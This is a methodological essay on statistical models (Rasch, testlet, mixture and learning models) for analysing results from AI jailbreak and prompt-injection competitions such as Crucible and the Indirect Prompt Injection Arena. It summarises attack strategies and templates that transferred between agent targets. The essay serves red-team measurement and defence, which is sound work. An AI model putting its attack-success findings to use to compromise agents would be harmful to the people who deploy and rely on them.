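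Other methods examine more than one pair of items at a time. In simulations reported in *The Effect of Item Response Dependency on Trait or Ability Dimensionality* (Spray and Ackerman, 1988), questions in a dependent chain stood out on a second principal component, a pattern of variation separate from the one that all questions shared. *A diagnostic procedure to detect departure* (Edwards, Houts and Cai, 2017) proposes leaving out one item at a time and refitting the model. If dropping one level of a game sharply lowers the estimated discrimination of the next, the two are probably dependent.

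### Why these tests can miss copying

Tests on pairs of challenges check whether players' results on one challenge are correlated with their own results on the other. Copying makes different players' results correlated with each other, which does not necessarily affect these tests.

Suppose 200 equally skilled players form 40 groups of five friends. On each challenge, half of the groups find a solution and share it with all their members, while the other groups find nothing. A group's success on one challenge is unrelated to its success on the others. For any pair of challenges, 25% of players are then expected to solve both, exactly as if everyone had worked alone, so the average Q3 is also the same as if they had. But each challenge's data contain only 40 independent results instead of 200. The true standard error of a challenge's difficulty is 0.32 logits, while the standard error calculated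 under the Rasch model is 0.14.

The tests may still flag some pairs of challenges as dependent when they have nothing in common, because with only 40 independent groups, Q3 varies by chance about as much as it would with 40 players. If some groups share more solutions than others throughout the event, their members will simply look more skilled.

Copying also makes challenges look easier. If 30% of players would solve a challenge alone and half of the others then get a leaked solution, the solve rate rises to 65%, which makes the challenge look 1.5 logits easier than it is for people working alone. Analysts can't detect this from the solve matrix alone, because a challenge with a leaked solution and an easy challenge produce the same column.

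An analyst can also correlate the residuals of two players across challenges, which Winsteps supports. With eleven challenges, though, each correlation uses at most eleven pairs of residuals. It would exceed 0.6 by chance about 2% of the time, and 217 players form 23,436 pairs, so several hundred pairs who had shared no tactics would look suspicious. Investigators of exam cheating often look for identical wrong answers, but a solve matrix can't show these because it records every failure as 0.

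The attack texts are much better evidence of copying. If one account solves a challenge and another submits nearly the same unusual text an hour later, copying is a plausible explanation, though both players might have taken the text from a public source. Organisers who want to measure copying should therefore keep duplicate attacks in the log, with user codes and timestamps, even if they exclude the duplicates when calculating success rates.

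### Repairs

For a known group of dependent challenges, a testlet model adds a term to the Rasch formula:

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + γ − b)))

Here γ is how much better or worse a player does on that group of challenges than their general skill predicts. The spread of γ across players measures the strength of the dependence. In the example with five challenges that share a template and six that don't, the model could attribute the spread of 1.3 logits to γ instead of to skill. A bifactor model is more flexible because it gives each challenge one discrimination for general skill and another for the group.

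Both models need challenges outside the group, because without them γ can't be separated from θ. They also assume that the same challenges belong together for every player. This assumption suits levels of one game, or defences that share a guardrail, better than it suits players' private templates. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, one user's template worked in 21 scenarios and another's in eight, so the right grouping differs from player to player.

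A simpler approach is to merge five dependent challenges into one item scored from 0 to 5 and fit a partial credit model, a version of the Rasch model for items with several possible scores. Local independence then only has to hold between the merged item and the other challenges. In the hyperactivity data, Christensen and colleagues found that merging the dependent items gave a better fit than deleting some of them and kept more information. *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures* points out that merging still loses information compared with separate items. This loss matters in a competition because the organisers usually want a difficulty estimate for each defence, and a merged item doesn't provide one.

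The Winsteps manual describes a way to keep the separate estimates. The analyst first estimates players' skill from challenges that show no dependence, holds those estimates fixed, and then estimates the difficulty of the dependent challenges. This should work well when many challenges are independent, since Ackerman found that a chain hardly affected the estimates for questions outside it.

If the organisers have the attack texts, an analyst can also find each player's templates, remove the results of every use after the first, and refit the model as a check. The analyst has to remove failures as well as solves, because removing only the solves would make the challenges look harder than they are.

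One way to account for copying is to resample whole groups of players, such as teams or chat communities, instead of individuals. The analyst draws groups at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, refits the model, and repeats this a few hundred times. The spread of the estimates gives a standard error that allows for sharing within groups. For the 40 groups of friends, it would be close to the correct 0.32. Resampling corrects only the standard error, so a challenge with a widely leaked solution would still look too easy.

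Jin instead uses a model in which each item's difficulty varies at random from group to group. A challenge would then have a lower difficulty for a group that has a leaked solution to it. In Jin's simulations, this model recovered the true values well, while standard models that ignored the dependence gave biased estimates and exaggerated how similar members of a group were in general ability. In four real data sets, including surveys of schools and couples, the standard models also understated the differences between items.

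Both methods require the analyst to know who belongs to which group. Jin tried to recover unknown groups by clustering people's residuals, which was useful but did not always detect the dependence. Team membership is usually in the log, but private chats are not. One large public chat server would put most players in a single group, leaving too few groups to resample. Organisers can reduce the problem in advance by giving players different versions of a challenge, for example with different secrets and different wording in the defence. A leaked password would then be useless to most other players, although a leaked template might still work.

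## Whether attack skill is a single ability

A single scale lets players differ in overall skill but not in which challenges suit them. Under the Rasch model, if challenge A is one logit easier than challenge B for a student, it is also one logit easier for a professional. Under the two-parameter model, that gap can change with skill, but it is still the same for any two players of equal skill.

Jailbreakers who are good at persuasion but poor at technical attacks, or the reverse, would break this rule. Suppose a competition has five persuasive and five technical challenges, all of difficulty 0. Half the players have a skill of 1 on the persuasive challenges and −1 on the technical ones, and the other half have the opposite skills. Each player can expect to solve 73% of one kind and 27% of the other, or five challenges in all. A marginal Rasch fit would show no differences in skill and would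 give every player a 50% chance of solving each challenge.

### Signs of a second skill

In that fit, players who are good at persuasion would do better than predicted on all the persuasive challenges and worse on all the technical ones. Q3, the correlation between two challenges' residuals, would be 0.21 for challenges of the same kind and −0.21 for challenges of different kinds. A template that works on several challenges can produce a similar cluster of correlated residuals. Unlike a template, a skill carries over to new challenges of the same kind, so an analyst may need results from further challenges to tell the two apart.

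Dozens of challenges produce too many pairs to inspect one by one. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying variables, called factors, that account for the correlations among all the columns. Ordinary correlations are a poor input when every result is 0 or 1, because their largest possible value depends on the solve rates. In the Hack The Box competition, 98% of active teams solved Re-Cars AI and 34% solved the final. Even if everyone who solved the final also solved Re-Cars AI, the correlation could not exceed 0.10. For Gate Chat and Pump Signals AI, with solve rates of 61% and 64%, the limit is 0.94. Factor analysis of such correlations tends to group challenges by difficulty, and an analyst may mistake the groups for separate skills. Tetrachoric correlations avoid this by estimating the correlation between two continuous variables behind the 0s and 1s.

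The analyst then has to decide how many factors to keep. *Development of the short Creative Expression Interest Scale* uses two common rules of thumb for judging whether a single factor is enough. The first factor should account for more than 20% of the variance, and its eigenvalue (a measure of how much variance it accounts for) should be more than three times the second factor's. Parallel analysis is stricter and keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the factor of the same rank in random data.

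If the response curves of two challenges cross, the Rasch model is wrong, but the challenges may only differ in discrimination. A single challenge with different curves for two groups of players is stronger evidence that attack skill is not a single ability.

Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) describes it as people of equal ability in different subgroups having systematically different chances of success on an item. In the uniform kind, the item is harder for one group by the same amount at every level of ability. In the non-uniform kind, the difference depends on ability, and the two groups' curves may cross. A common test is a regression that predicts whether a player solves the item from the player's skill and group. Including the product of skill and group as a predictor also tests for the non-uniform kind.

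The test can only detect differences in a group's advantage between challenges. If one group does better on every challenge by the same number of logits, the group may be more skilled, or every challenge may favour it, and the solve matrix can't distinguish the two. An analyst therefore measures the group's general advantage on a set of challenges assumed to be fair, then looks for challenges where the advantage is larger or smaller.

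These departures can be large. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared language models' results on translated test questions with their results in English. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of the questions functioned differently, and the mean shift in difficulty was 1.14 logits after correction for general differences between languages. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the figures were 32% and 1.50 logits. The mean shifts ignore direction, so estimation error alone would put them above zero. Language could matter to human attackers too, since a challenge that depends on subtle persuasion in English may be harder for players who write English as a second language.

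### What a second skill costs in data

The usual model with two skills is

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the player's two skills, a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the challenge depends on each, and d is how easy the challenge is for someone with zero on both. A purely persuasive challenge would have a₂ = 0.

Because the skills add together, strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. If a₁ and a₂ are both 1 and d is 0, a player with skills of 2 and −2 has the same 50% chance as a player with skills of 0 and 0. That seems wrong for a multi-step exploit, where a player who can't do one of the steps fails. Another version of the model multiplies the chances of passing each step, which gives the first player about a 10% chance and the second 25%.

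With J challenges and D skills, the additive model has J(D + 1) − D(D − 1)/2 challenge parameters. For eleven challenges, that is 22 with one skill, 32 with two and 41 with three. Jiang, Wang and Weiss (2016) ran simulations in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimation of Item Parameters* and found that 500 people were enough for accurate estimates in most cases, but that tests with 240 items needed 1,000. Their items had ordered rating-scale answers, which usually carry more information than a solve or a failure. *Sample Size Requirements for Applying Diagnostic Classification Models* studied models that sort people by whether they have mastered each of several skills. Results were poor with fewer than 200 people, and precise estimates generally needed at least 500. The Hack The Box competition had 217 active teams, and 72 of them solved everything, so their results give no information about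 which challenges suited them.

### Automated and manual play on Crucible

Automation is the most obvious candidate for a second skill in published records of human attackers. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* counted a user's work on a challenge as automated if any session involved a script. Of the 347 automated user-challenge pairs, 69.5% ended in a solve, compared with 47.6% of the other 6,280. Easier challenges don't explain the gap, because at each challenge's manual solve rate the automated pairs would have produced about 168 solves (48%) instead of 241.

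If automated players were just higher on a single ability scale, their advantage in log-odds would be about the same on every challenge. Their advantage seems to vary widely, and manual play did better on five of the 30 challenges. But 17 challenges had fewer than ten automated users. The counts below are derived from the paper's rounded percentages.

| Challenge | Automated users who solved it | Manual users who solved it | Automated advantage in logits (95% interval) |
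|---|---|---|---|
| deeptweak | 9 of 16 | 0 of 17 | No finite estimate |
| popcorn | 11 of 22 | 0 of 4 | No finite estimate |
| turtle | 3 of 4 | 7 of 83 | 3.5 (1.1 to 5.9) |
| probe | 4 of 5 | 17 of 102 | 3.0 (0.7 to 5.2) |
| puppeteer3 | 23 of 32 | 159 of 304 | 0.8 (0.0 to 1.6) |
| whatistheflag3 | 7 of 14 | 106 of 208 | 0.0 (−1.1 to 1.0) |
| extractor | 4 of 15 | 273 of 816 | −0.3 (−1.5 to 0.8) |
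| librarian | 1 of 4 | 32 of 78 | −0.7 (−3.0 to 1.6) |

The solve rate on popcorn was 50% for automated attacks and 0% for manual ones, but only four people tried it by hand. If its 11 solvers had been a random selection of its 26 users, there would have been a 9% chance that all four manual users failed. Deeptweak is much stronger evidence, since the same calculation gives about 3 in 10,000. For fragile and miner, even the number of automated solves is uncertain, because the paper's text reports one each while its percentages imply two each.

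Pooling the comparisons within all 30 challenges gives an automated advantage of about 1.1 logits. Testing whether this advantage is the same on every challenge gives a chi-squared of 41 on 29 degrees of freedom. If it were the same, chance would produce a value at least that large about 6% of the time. Extractor, deeptweak, turtle and whatistheflag3 account for more than half of the chi-squared. The test is only approximate because many counts are tiny and the same users appear on several challenges. Still, most of the variation could be noise around a constant advantage, which would be compatible with a single ability scale.

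The differences also don't follow an obvious theme. In both popcorn and librarian, players try to get protected data out of a database through a language model. Automation seems to help on popcorn but not on librarian, though librarian had only four automated users.

Selection is a more serious problem than the small counts. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* acknowledges that people have little reason to write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes, but do have reason to when they get stuck on a hard one. This may exaggerate the benefit of automation on the hardest challenges. Of the 347 automated pairings, 187 also included manual sessions, so many users may have switched to a script after failing by hand. Tests for differential item functioning assume that people belong to their groups before they see the item, as with native language, but here the group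 can depend on how the attempt is going.

The labels also depend partly on effort. The researchers provisionally labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and most sessions with ten or fewer as manual, then applied a trained classifier and two language-model judges. The paper notes that quick automated attacks may look manual, so a script that succeeded on its third request could be labelled a manual solve. A better comparison would group users by whether they had automated earlier challenges, then compare users with similar skill and numbers of attempts on the next one.

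### Attack strategies in three agent settings

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had 18 scenarios in which agents used tools such as e-mail, 15 in which they wrote code and eight in which they operated a computer through its screen. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and ranked them by success rate in each of the three settings. Only one strategy, hiding a harmful command among harmless ones, was in the top three for more than one setting. The researchers expected little overlap, because the attacker's goals differ between settings.

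This is weak evidence that each setting needs its own skill. If the three rankings were random, we would also expect one overlap between their top threes. Across the whole contest, 24 of the 27 strategies had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, so small differences could decide which ones reached the top three. According to the paper, one participant may also have made many attempts with a single strategy. A strategy could therefore rank highly because a skilled player favoured it.

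Even a real difference between strategies would not show that players have separate skills, because a good attacker might know which strategy suits each setting and be equally far ahead of other players in tool use, coding and computer use. To test this, an analyst would estimate each player's skill separately in each setting, then correlate the estimates after allowing for their errors. Correlations near 1 would support a single scale. The paper reports no such analysis, although the full data, which the UK and US government AI institutes hold, might permit one.

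Research on conventional hacking is also inconclusive. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) identified 1,964 uses of attack techniques in the network logs of human attackers and sorted them into 11 categories. Stable differences between people accounted for 25.5% of the variance in the counts. But the study measured how often people used each technique, not whether it worked. Reconnaissance made up 71% of all uses, so much of the remaining variance may only reflect that nearly everyone did more reconnaissance than anything else.

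### Three factors among language models

The most direct test in AI safety of whether ability has one dimension or several used language models, not attackers, as test-takers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted two-parameter IRT models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the estimated abilities of the 134 with complete scores.

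One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The single factor easily passed the 20% rule of thumb, yet it fitted badly. One measure of error was 0.32, when a close fit would be below 0.06. The researchers settled on three factors:

- Refusal strictness, or how readily a model declines requests. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.
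- Truthfulness, which was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01).
- Contextual harm, which had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The third factor is the least certain. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks that the study scored by matching strings of text, so part of what they share may be the scoring method. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted multidimensional models directly to the individual prompts, adding a second ability greatly improved predictions for models left out of the fit. Adding a third helped less than half as much, and by one criterion two abilities were better than three. They treat "at least two abilities" as the robust conclusion.

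This result does not establish whether human attack skill is a single ability, because the test-takers are models that resist or answer prompts. Refusal strictness has no obvious counterpart in an attacker. Target models could differ in several ways while attackers differ in only one, or the reverse. The same methods would work on a competition's solve matrix, but fitting them directly would require far more complete records than Crucible's, where the median user tried two challenges.

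### When one scale is good enough

Few tests measure exactly one thing. *Measurement equivalence of the Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire (4DSQ)* calls a scale "essentially unidimensional" when one large factor drives most of the responses and smaller factors have little effect on the scores. A bifactor model can check this. It gives every item a general factor and some items a group factor as well. *Dimensionality and scale properties of the Edinburgh Depression Scale (EDS)* compares each item's loading (how strongly it depends on a factor) in a one-factor model with its loading on the general factor of a bifactor model. If the two loadings are close, a single scale is justified.

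*Electronic Health Literacy in Swiss-German Parents* applied this kind of check to eight questions answered by 703 people. The general factor accounted for 76% of the variance the questions shared. Ignoring the other factors changed the loadings by about 9% on average, a difference described in the paper as negligible. But two questions depended more on their group factor than on the general one. Similarly, a single scale for a jailbreak competition could rank players well but describe a few challenges badly.

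The practical case for one scale is strongest when there are few challenges. Suppose attackers have two skills, each with a standard deviation of 1 logit and a correlation of 0.7 between them. The average of the two then has a correlation of 0.92 with each, so reporting only the average loses little. Separate scores would add little for individual players. The true difference between a player's two skills would have a standard deviation of 0.77 logits. With five challenges for one skill and six for the other, the standard error of the estimated difference would be at least 1.21 logits, so most players who appeared to be specialists would appear so by chance.

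A single scale also has a drawback, because the mix of challenges determines what it measures. With 18 tool-use scenarios and eight computer-use scenarios, a specialist in tool use would get a higher θ than an equally good specialist in computer use. If the numbers were swapped, the computer-use specialist would get the higher θ. A company that only deploys a coding agent may find results from coding scenarios alone more useful, even though they are less precise.

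### Teams and players who use AI agents

Team results can hide a second skill. For example, a persuader might have a 73% chance of solving a persuasive challenge and a 27% chance of solving a technical one, while a technical specialist has the opposite chances. If they work independently and the team gets credit when either succeeds, the team has an 80% chance on both kinds. Results from such teams could fit a single scale well even though every member is a specialist. If solo players compete in the same event, the response matrix mixes players with uneven profiles and teams with flat ones.

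AI assistance could have a larger effect. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, fitted an item response model to 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. The model predicted unseen answers clearly better when each person had separate abilities for working alone and with AI than when each had only one. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone. If both abilities are normally distributed, the person in a pair who is better alone would also be better with AI about 61% of the time at the lower correlation and 72% at the higher. The study used ordinary questions, not attacks, but it suggests that a ranking of unaided players may not hold once they use AI.

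AI agents may also change which challenges are hard. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional security contests in which teams with agents and unaided players share a scoreboard. At one event, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the other three, one was about eight gigabytes, too large for the AI tools to take in, one involved a game on a physical console, and one involved persuading the organisers in person. An unaided player might find the console game easier than a cryptography challenge that an agent solves in seconds, in which case no single order of difficulty would suit both kinds of player.

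A mixture Rasch model allows for this by assuming that players belong to hidden classes, each with its own difficulties:

P(solve) = Σ π_g / (1 + exp(−(θ_g − b_g)))

Here π_g is the share of players in class g, θ_g is the player's skill on that class's scale, and b_g is the challenge's difficulty for that class. *The Q-Matrix Anchored Mixture Rasch Model* describes the mixture model as a Rasch model that holds within each class, while difficulties and skill distributions can differ between classes.

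Suppose challenge A has difficulty −1 for unaided players and 1 for players with agents, while challenge B has the reverse. If the two classes of player are the same size and everyone has a skill of 0, both challenges have a solve rate of 50%, so an ordinary Rasch fit would rate them equally hard. A mixture fit could separate the classes using many such challenges. An unaided player is 7.4 times as likely as a player with an agent to solve A and fail B. A player with that result therefore has an 88% chance of being unaided, and the same result on a second such pair would raise the chance to 98%.

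The classes need not match the groups an analyst has in mind. Hauenstein, Embretson and Kim (2024), in *Psychometric Modeling to Identify Examinees' Strategy Differences during Testing*, fitted mixture Rasch models to 301 military recruits who took a 30-item reasoning test, and kept three classes. Their average chances of a right answer were 44%, 68% and 84%, and their average times per item were about 21, 26 and 31 seconds. The lowest-scoring class spent too little time on difficult items, especially near the end, so the researchers inferred that its members had not kept up the best strategy throughout the test. In a jailbreak competition, a mixture model might likewise separate people who persisted from those who lost interest, rather than AI users from everyone else.

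*Setting a standard for low reading proficiency* points out that skill estimates from different classes are not directly comparable, because the classes may differ in strategy as well as level. Hauenstein and colleagues' software set the average difficulty to zero within each class, so a skill of 1 could mean something different in each. The organisers could avoid this problem by keeping separate leaderboards for unaided players and players with agents. To rank the two groups together, they would need some challenges that are equally hard for both, and they can't prove from the solve matrix that any are.

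If players declare whether they use AI, the analyst can estimate difficulties for each known group without inferring classes. Some players will use an agent on only a few challenges, as many Crucible users did with scripts. A standard mixture model can't represent them properly because it puts each player in one class for the whole event. Recording AI use for each attempt would be better.

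## Learning and changing targets during a competition

It is reasonable to assume that skills and difficulties stay fixed during an hour-long exam, but competitions can last weeks, and Crucible's log covers more than a year. In that time, individual players improve with practice, the whole field improves as tactics spread, and operators patch or replace target models.

| Change | When it happens | Parameter it alters | Error in an ordinary Rasch fit |
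|---|---|---|---|
| A player practises | As that player tries more challenges | That player's θ | Challenges that players usually try late look too easy |
| Tactics spread | As the days pass | Everyone's θ, including newcomers' | Challenges that open late look too easy |
| An operator changes a target | On a particular date | b for that target's challenges | The estimated b falls between the old and new values |

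Suppose a replacement model raises a challenge's difficulty from 0 to 2 halfway through an event. Players with a skill of 0 solve it 50% of the time before the change and 12% afterwards, or 31% overall. The fitted difficulty estimate would be 0.8, which is wrong for both versions.

Newcomers' results help separate the effect of practice from the spread of tactics. Someone who joins on day 20 has had no practice on the platform but may have read about what works. If newcomers on day 20 do better than newcomers did on day 1, on the same unchanged challenges, either tactics have spread or the event has begun to attract stronger players.

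Unchanged challenges also help to measure a patch. Suppose the solve rate on a patched challenge stays at 30% while solve rates on unchanged challenges rise from 30% to 50%. Players then gained about 0.85 logits in skill, and the patch made its challenge about 0.85 logits harder. This assumes that the new tactics would have worked equally well on the unpatched version. If operators change every target on the same day, the effect of the patches can't be separated from a change in skill, because raising every difficulty has the same effect on solve rates as lowering every skill by the same amount.

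### A constant gain per challenge

The simplest model of practice adds one term to the Rasch formula:

logit P = θ + γt − b

Here t is the number of challenges the player tried earlier, γ is the gain in logits from each one, and θ is now the player's starting skill.

A player who attempts ten equally hard challenges, starting with skill equal to the challenges' difficulty, has a 50% chance of success on the first. If the player gains 0.3 logits of skill per challenge, the nine earlier challenges have added 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 logits by the tenth, and the chance is 94%. An ordinary Rasch model has no term for this gain (γ), so it estimates the tenth challenge to be 2.7 logits easier than the first.

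Adding γ to the model doesn't help if everyone plays in the same order. Number the challenges in that order, so that challenge j always follows j − 1 others:

logit P = θ + γ(j − 1) − bⱼ

Now choose any number c, add c to γ, and add c(j − 1) to each bⱼ. The additions cancel:

θ + (γ + c)(j − 1) − [bⱼ + c(j − 1)] = θ + γ(j − 1) − bⱼ

Each player's chance of solving each challenge stays the same, so the likelihood is the same for any value of γ, however many players there are. Verhelst and Glas (1991) give this result in *A Dynamic Generalization Of The Rasch Model*. In the example, the records fit equally well whether nobody learns and each challenge is 0.3 logits easier than the last, or players gain 0.5 logits each time and each challenge is 0.2 logits harder than the last.

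Crucible's "whatistheflag" series shows how much learning can affect estimates of difficulty. Across its six increasingly complex challenges, the solve rate falls from 73% on the first to 45% on the sixth, a drop of 1.2 logits. Suppose that users took the challenges in order and that those who tried each one had the same average skill at the start. If they learned nothing along the way, the sixth challenge is 1.2 logits harder than the first. If each of the first five challenges raised their skill by 0.3 logits, the sixth is 2.7 logits harder. The true gap could be wider, because only 122 users tried the sixth challenge, compared with 394 for the first, and those who continued may have been more skilled from the start.

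### Varying the order

Two orders are enough to separate learning from difficulty. Suppose organisers assign players at random to try challenge A first or challenge B first. As before, skill cancels among players who solved exactly one of the two:

| | Solved only A | Solved only B |
|---|---|---|
| Tried A first | 30 | 30 |
| Tried B first | 48 | 12 |

Players who tried A first had practice before trying B, so the logarithm of their ratio, log(30/30) = 0, estimates b_B − b_A − γ. For players who tried B first, the logarithm is log(48/12) = 1.39, which estimates b_B − b_A + γ. Half the sum of the two logarithms estimates the gap in difficulty, and half their difference estimates the gain from practice. Both estimates happen to be 0.69 logits, with a standard error of 0.21.

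For longer lists, Verhelst and Glas show that two orders are still enough if the gain per challenge is constant and at least one challenge appears in different positions. If the gain can vary along the way, the choice of orders matters. Reversing a list of ten for half the players swaps the first and tenth challenges, the second and ninth, and so on. Each pair then occupies two positions where no other challenge appears, so the analyst can't compare one pair with another. Moving the first challenge to the end for half the players, and the rest up one place, avoids this problem.

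Giving each player the challenges in a random order is simpler and allows a precise estimate of the average gain. If 100 players each try ten challenges, with about an even chance of solving each, the standard error of γ is roughly 0.02 logits. For a single player it is at least 0.22, almost as large as the gain of 0.3 in the example, so ten challenges give little information about which players learn fastest.

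Most competitions let players choose the order of challenges, so it varies, but not randomly. If nearly everyone starts with the challenge that looks easiest, the order varies too little to help estimate learning. Players who start with the challenges that suit them cause a worse problem. Suppose each player finds five of the ten challenges one logit easier than average and the other five one logit harder, and tries the easier five first. The easier five differ between players, so the challenges are equally hard overall. If players gain 0.3 logits per challenge, their log-odds of success rise over the first five challenges, drop by 1.7 at the sixth, and then rise again. A straight line fitted to all ten points is almost flat, so the analyst would conclude that nobody learned. Quitting can instead make learning look faster than it is, because the players who reach a tenth challenge may be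 the ones who learn quickly.

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena introduced some randomness without restricting players. Dziemian and colleagues explain that the menu listed the models alphabetically under names randomized for each player, with the first as the default. An analyst could compare players who had a given model at the top of their list with those who had it at the bottom. Position on the list can't depend on skill, so if the first group tended to attack that model earlier, a difference between the two groups' success on it would be evidence of learning.

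### Cumulative breaks in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Dziemian and colleagues plotted the running total of successful attacks against the number of attempts for each model in the contest. The lines are close to straight, so the success rate stayed roughly constant.

The curves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, SecAlign 70B and Qwen3 VL 235B have steeper stretches between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and the paper suggests that players had found effective strategies and were reusing them. It links sharp bends in the curves for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 more firmly to the discovery of templates that worked widely. Since four of the five template clusters came from one user each, a steep stretch may reflect one busy player rather than improvement among players generally. The curves can also bend for reasons unrelated to attackers. For example, SecAlign's curve flattened because its API was temporarily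 unavailable.

A nearly straight line is weak evidence against learning, partly because running totals hide gradual change. Suppose the success rate on a model rises steadily from 3% to 4% over 20,000 attempts, a gain of 0.3 logits. The curve ends at 700 successes and is at 325 halfway through, where a straight line would be at 350. Few readers would notice that bend on a chart with 13 curves.

Even an exactly constant ratio would be compatible with a lot of learning, because players could switch freely between scenarios. In this invented case, players' odds of success double on every scenario of one model while they move on to harder ones:

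| | Early attempts | Late attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on easy scenarios | 5% | 9.5% |
| Success rate on hard scenarios | 1% | 2% |
| Share of attempts on easy scenarios | 80% | 30% |
| Overall success rate | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Players had good reason to change targets, since the contest's second main wave brought new scenarios. Newcomers may also have joined as others improved, which would hold the average down. The way the contest counted success could hide learning too. Players chose which attempts to submit to the judges. They submitted only a quarter, and the rest counted as failures. The data also exclude duplicate attacks, so a player who had learned what worked and sent it to the same target again would add nothing to the curve.

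A rising ratio wouldn't prove that anyone learned either, because weaker players may have given up. A better test would compare the same players' early and late attempts on the same model and on scenarios of known difficulty.

### Late entrants and replaced models

A target that joins late faces attackers who have already practised on other targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that OpenAI's o3 entered the 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition late, "potentially inflating its observed attack success rate". For example, if the success rate against a model rose steadily from 2% to 6% over four weeks, with the same number of attempts each week, the average would be 4%. An equally robust model present only in the last week would average 5.5%.

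Adding a model late in the competition can also make it look stronger, because players have less time to find its particular weaknesses. They may break it in fewer scenarios even if each attempt is more likely to succeed.

Learning during a competition also makes it harder to interpret evidence about how attacks transfer between models. The researchers found that attacks that broke o3 worked unusually well on other models, and they regard such transfer as typical of attacks on robust models. But players who reached o3 late probably tried their best templates on it first, and those templates might have transferred well however robust o3 was.

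When a model is added late, the simplest correction is to compare attempts on it only with attempts made on other models after it was added. This correction would suit GPT-5.1, which Gray Swan added to the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena at the start of the second main wave. The attack success rate for GPT-5.1 covers only that wave, while the other models' rates cover both.

On Crucible, replaced models are a smaller problem than they first appear. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* says that model changes offered a chance to see how vulnerabilities evolved, and it dates the models behind 23 of the 30 challenges. Ten of these challenges moved from Mixtral to Llama 3.3 on 25 March 2025, but the log ends on 21 March. Among the dated challenges, only "probe" changed model while the log was running, moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini two days after its listed start. "Fragile"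 used a different hosting company for less than a day.

The listing omits seven challenges. Eleven of the others have the same start date, 24 September 2024, seven months after the log begins. If any of those eleven were open earlier, the models they used then are unknown. A provider can also update a model without changing its name. Where a replacement is recorded, the analyst can treat the old and new versions as two challenges, each with its own b. Players who tried both versions, or tried other challenges alongside them, keep the two on one scale.

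Start dates also matter on Crucible because regular users had almost a year to practise between the first "whatistheflag" challenge, which opened in February 2024, and "deeptweak", which opened in January 2025. A single fit to the whole log would give those users the same skill estimate in 2025 as when they joined.

### When success itself teaches

The growth model counts every challenge tried, solved or not. Verhelst and Glas concentrate on models in which a success changes later chances. In a simple version,

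logit P = θ + δr − b

where r is the number of challenges the player has already solved and δ is the gain from each solve.

A model of learning during a competition can treat "challenge 3 after no solves", "challenge 3 after one solve" and "challenge 3 after two solves" as separate items, each with its own difficulty. Each player meets only one of the three, so the other two are recorded as missing. Eleven challenges in a fixed order become 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66 items. From each player's results in order, the model estimates a difficulty for every item, which shows how much easier a challenge becomes after earlier solves.

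As with locked levels, a marginal fit can ignore these blanks, but a conditional fit is impossible. The list of items a player met determines every result except the last, and the player's total score then determines that one, leaving no variation to fit.

A fixed order is less of a problem here than in the growth model, because players who reach the same challenge have solved different numbers of earlier ones. But skilled players also have more solves, so the fit has to separate the effect of skill from the effect of learning, which it can't do with only two challenges. Suppose half the players solve the first challenge, and 59% of those players and 41% of the others solve the second. These figures could come from a normal spread of skill with a standard deviation of 1 logit and no learning, or from players of identical skill who gain 0.73 logits from a solve.

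Longer records can separate the two explanations. If three challenges are equally hard and nobody learns, an attacker is as likely to miss only the first as to miss only the third, but if attackers learn from success, missing only the first is more likely. An analyst can test for this learning by fitting the model with and without δ and comparing twice the difference in log-likelihood with the 3.84 cut-off used for X² and G². The estimated size of δ still depends on the skill distribution assumed in the marginal fit.

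The 66-item model works only if each item has at least one solve and one failure. In the Hack The Box competition, only two teams solved the final without solving all of the first ten challenges. If every team left the final until last, at least eight of its eleven versions would have no solves. Using a single δ avoids this problem by assuming that each solve helps equally.

Verhelst and Glas also let players learn from failures, by a different amount than from successes. If the two amounts are equal, the result is the growth model, and the gain again can't be detected when the challenges come in a fixed order. In most of their versions, a solve on the first day helps as much as one an hour ago, an assumption they call "somewhat unrealistic". One exception, adapted from a model of rats that tended to repeat their last choice, uses only the previous result. It needs just 21 items for eleven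 challenges, and would suit players who carry a tactic that has just worked into the next challenge.

### Learning-curve models from education

Designers of tutoring software have developed their own models for tracking pupils while they learn. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (Sigfrid, Fackle-Fornius and Miller, 2024) reviews several of them. Three could apply to a competition if an analyst first labels each challenge with the skills it requires.

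| Model | Takes in | Returns | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Factors Analysis | Earlier tries at each skill | Each player's starting level and the gain per try | Learning slows down or comes in jumps |
| Performance Factors Analysis | Earlier solves and failures at each skill | The effect of each solve and each failure | Challenges that need the same skills differ in difficulty |
| Knowledge tracing | Solves and failures in order | The probability that a player has mastered the skill | Challenges that need the same skill differ in difficulty |

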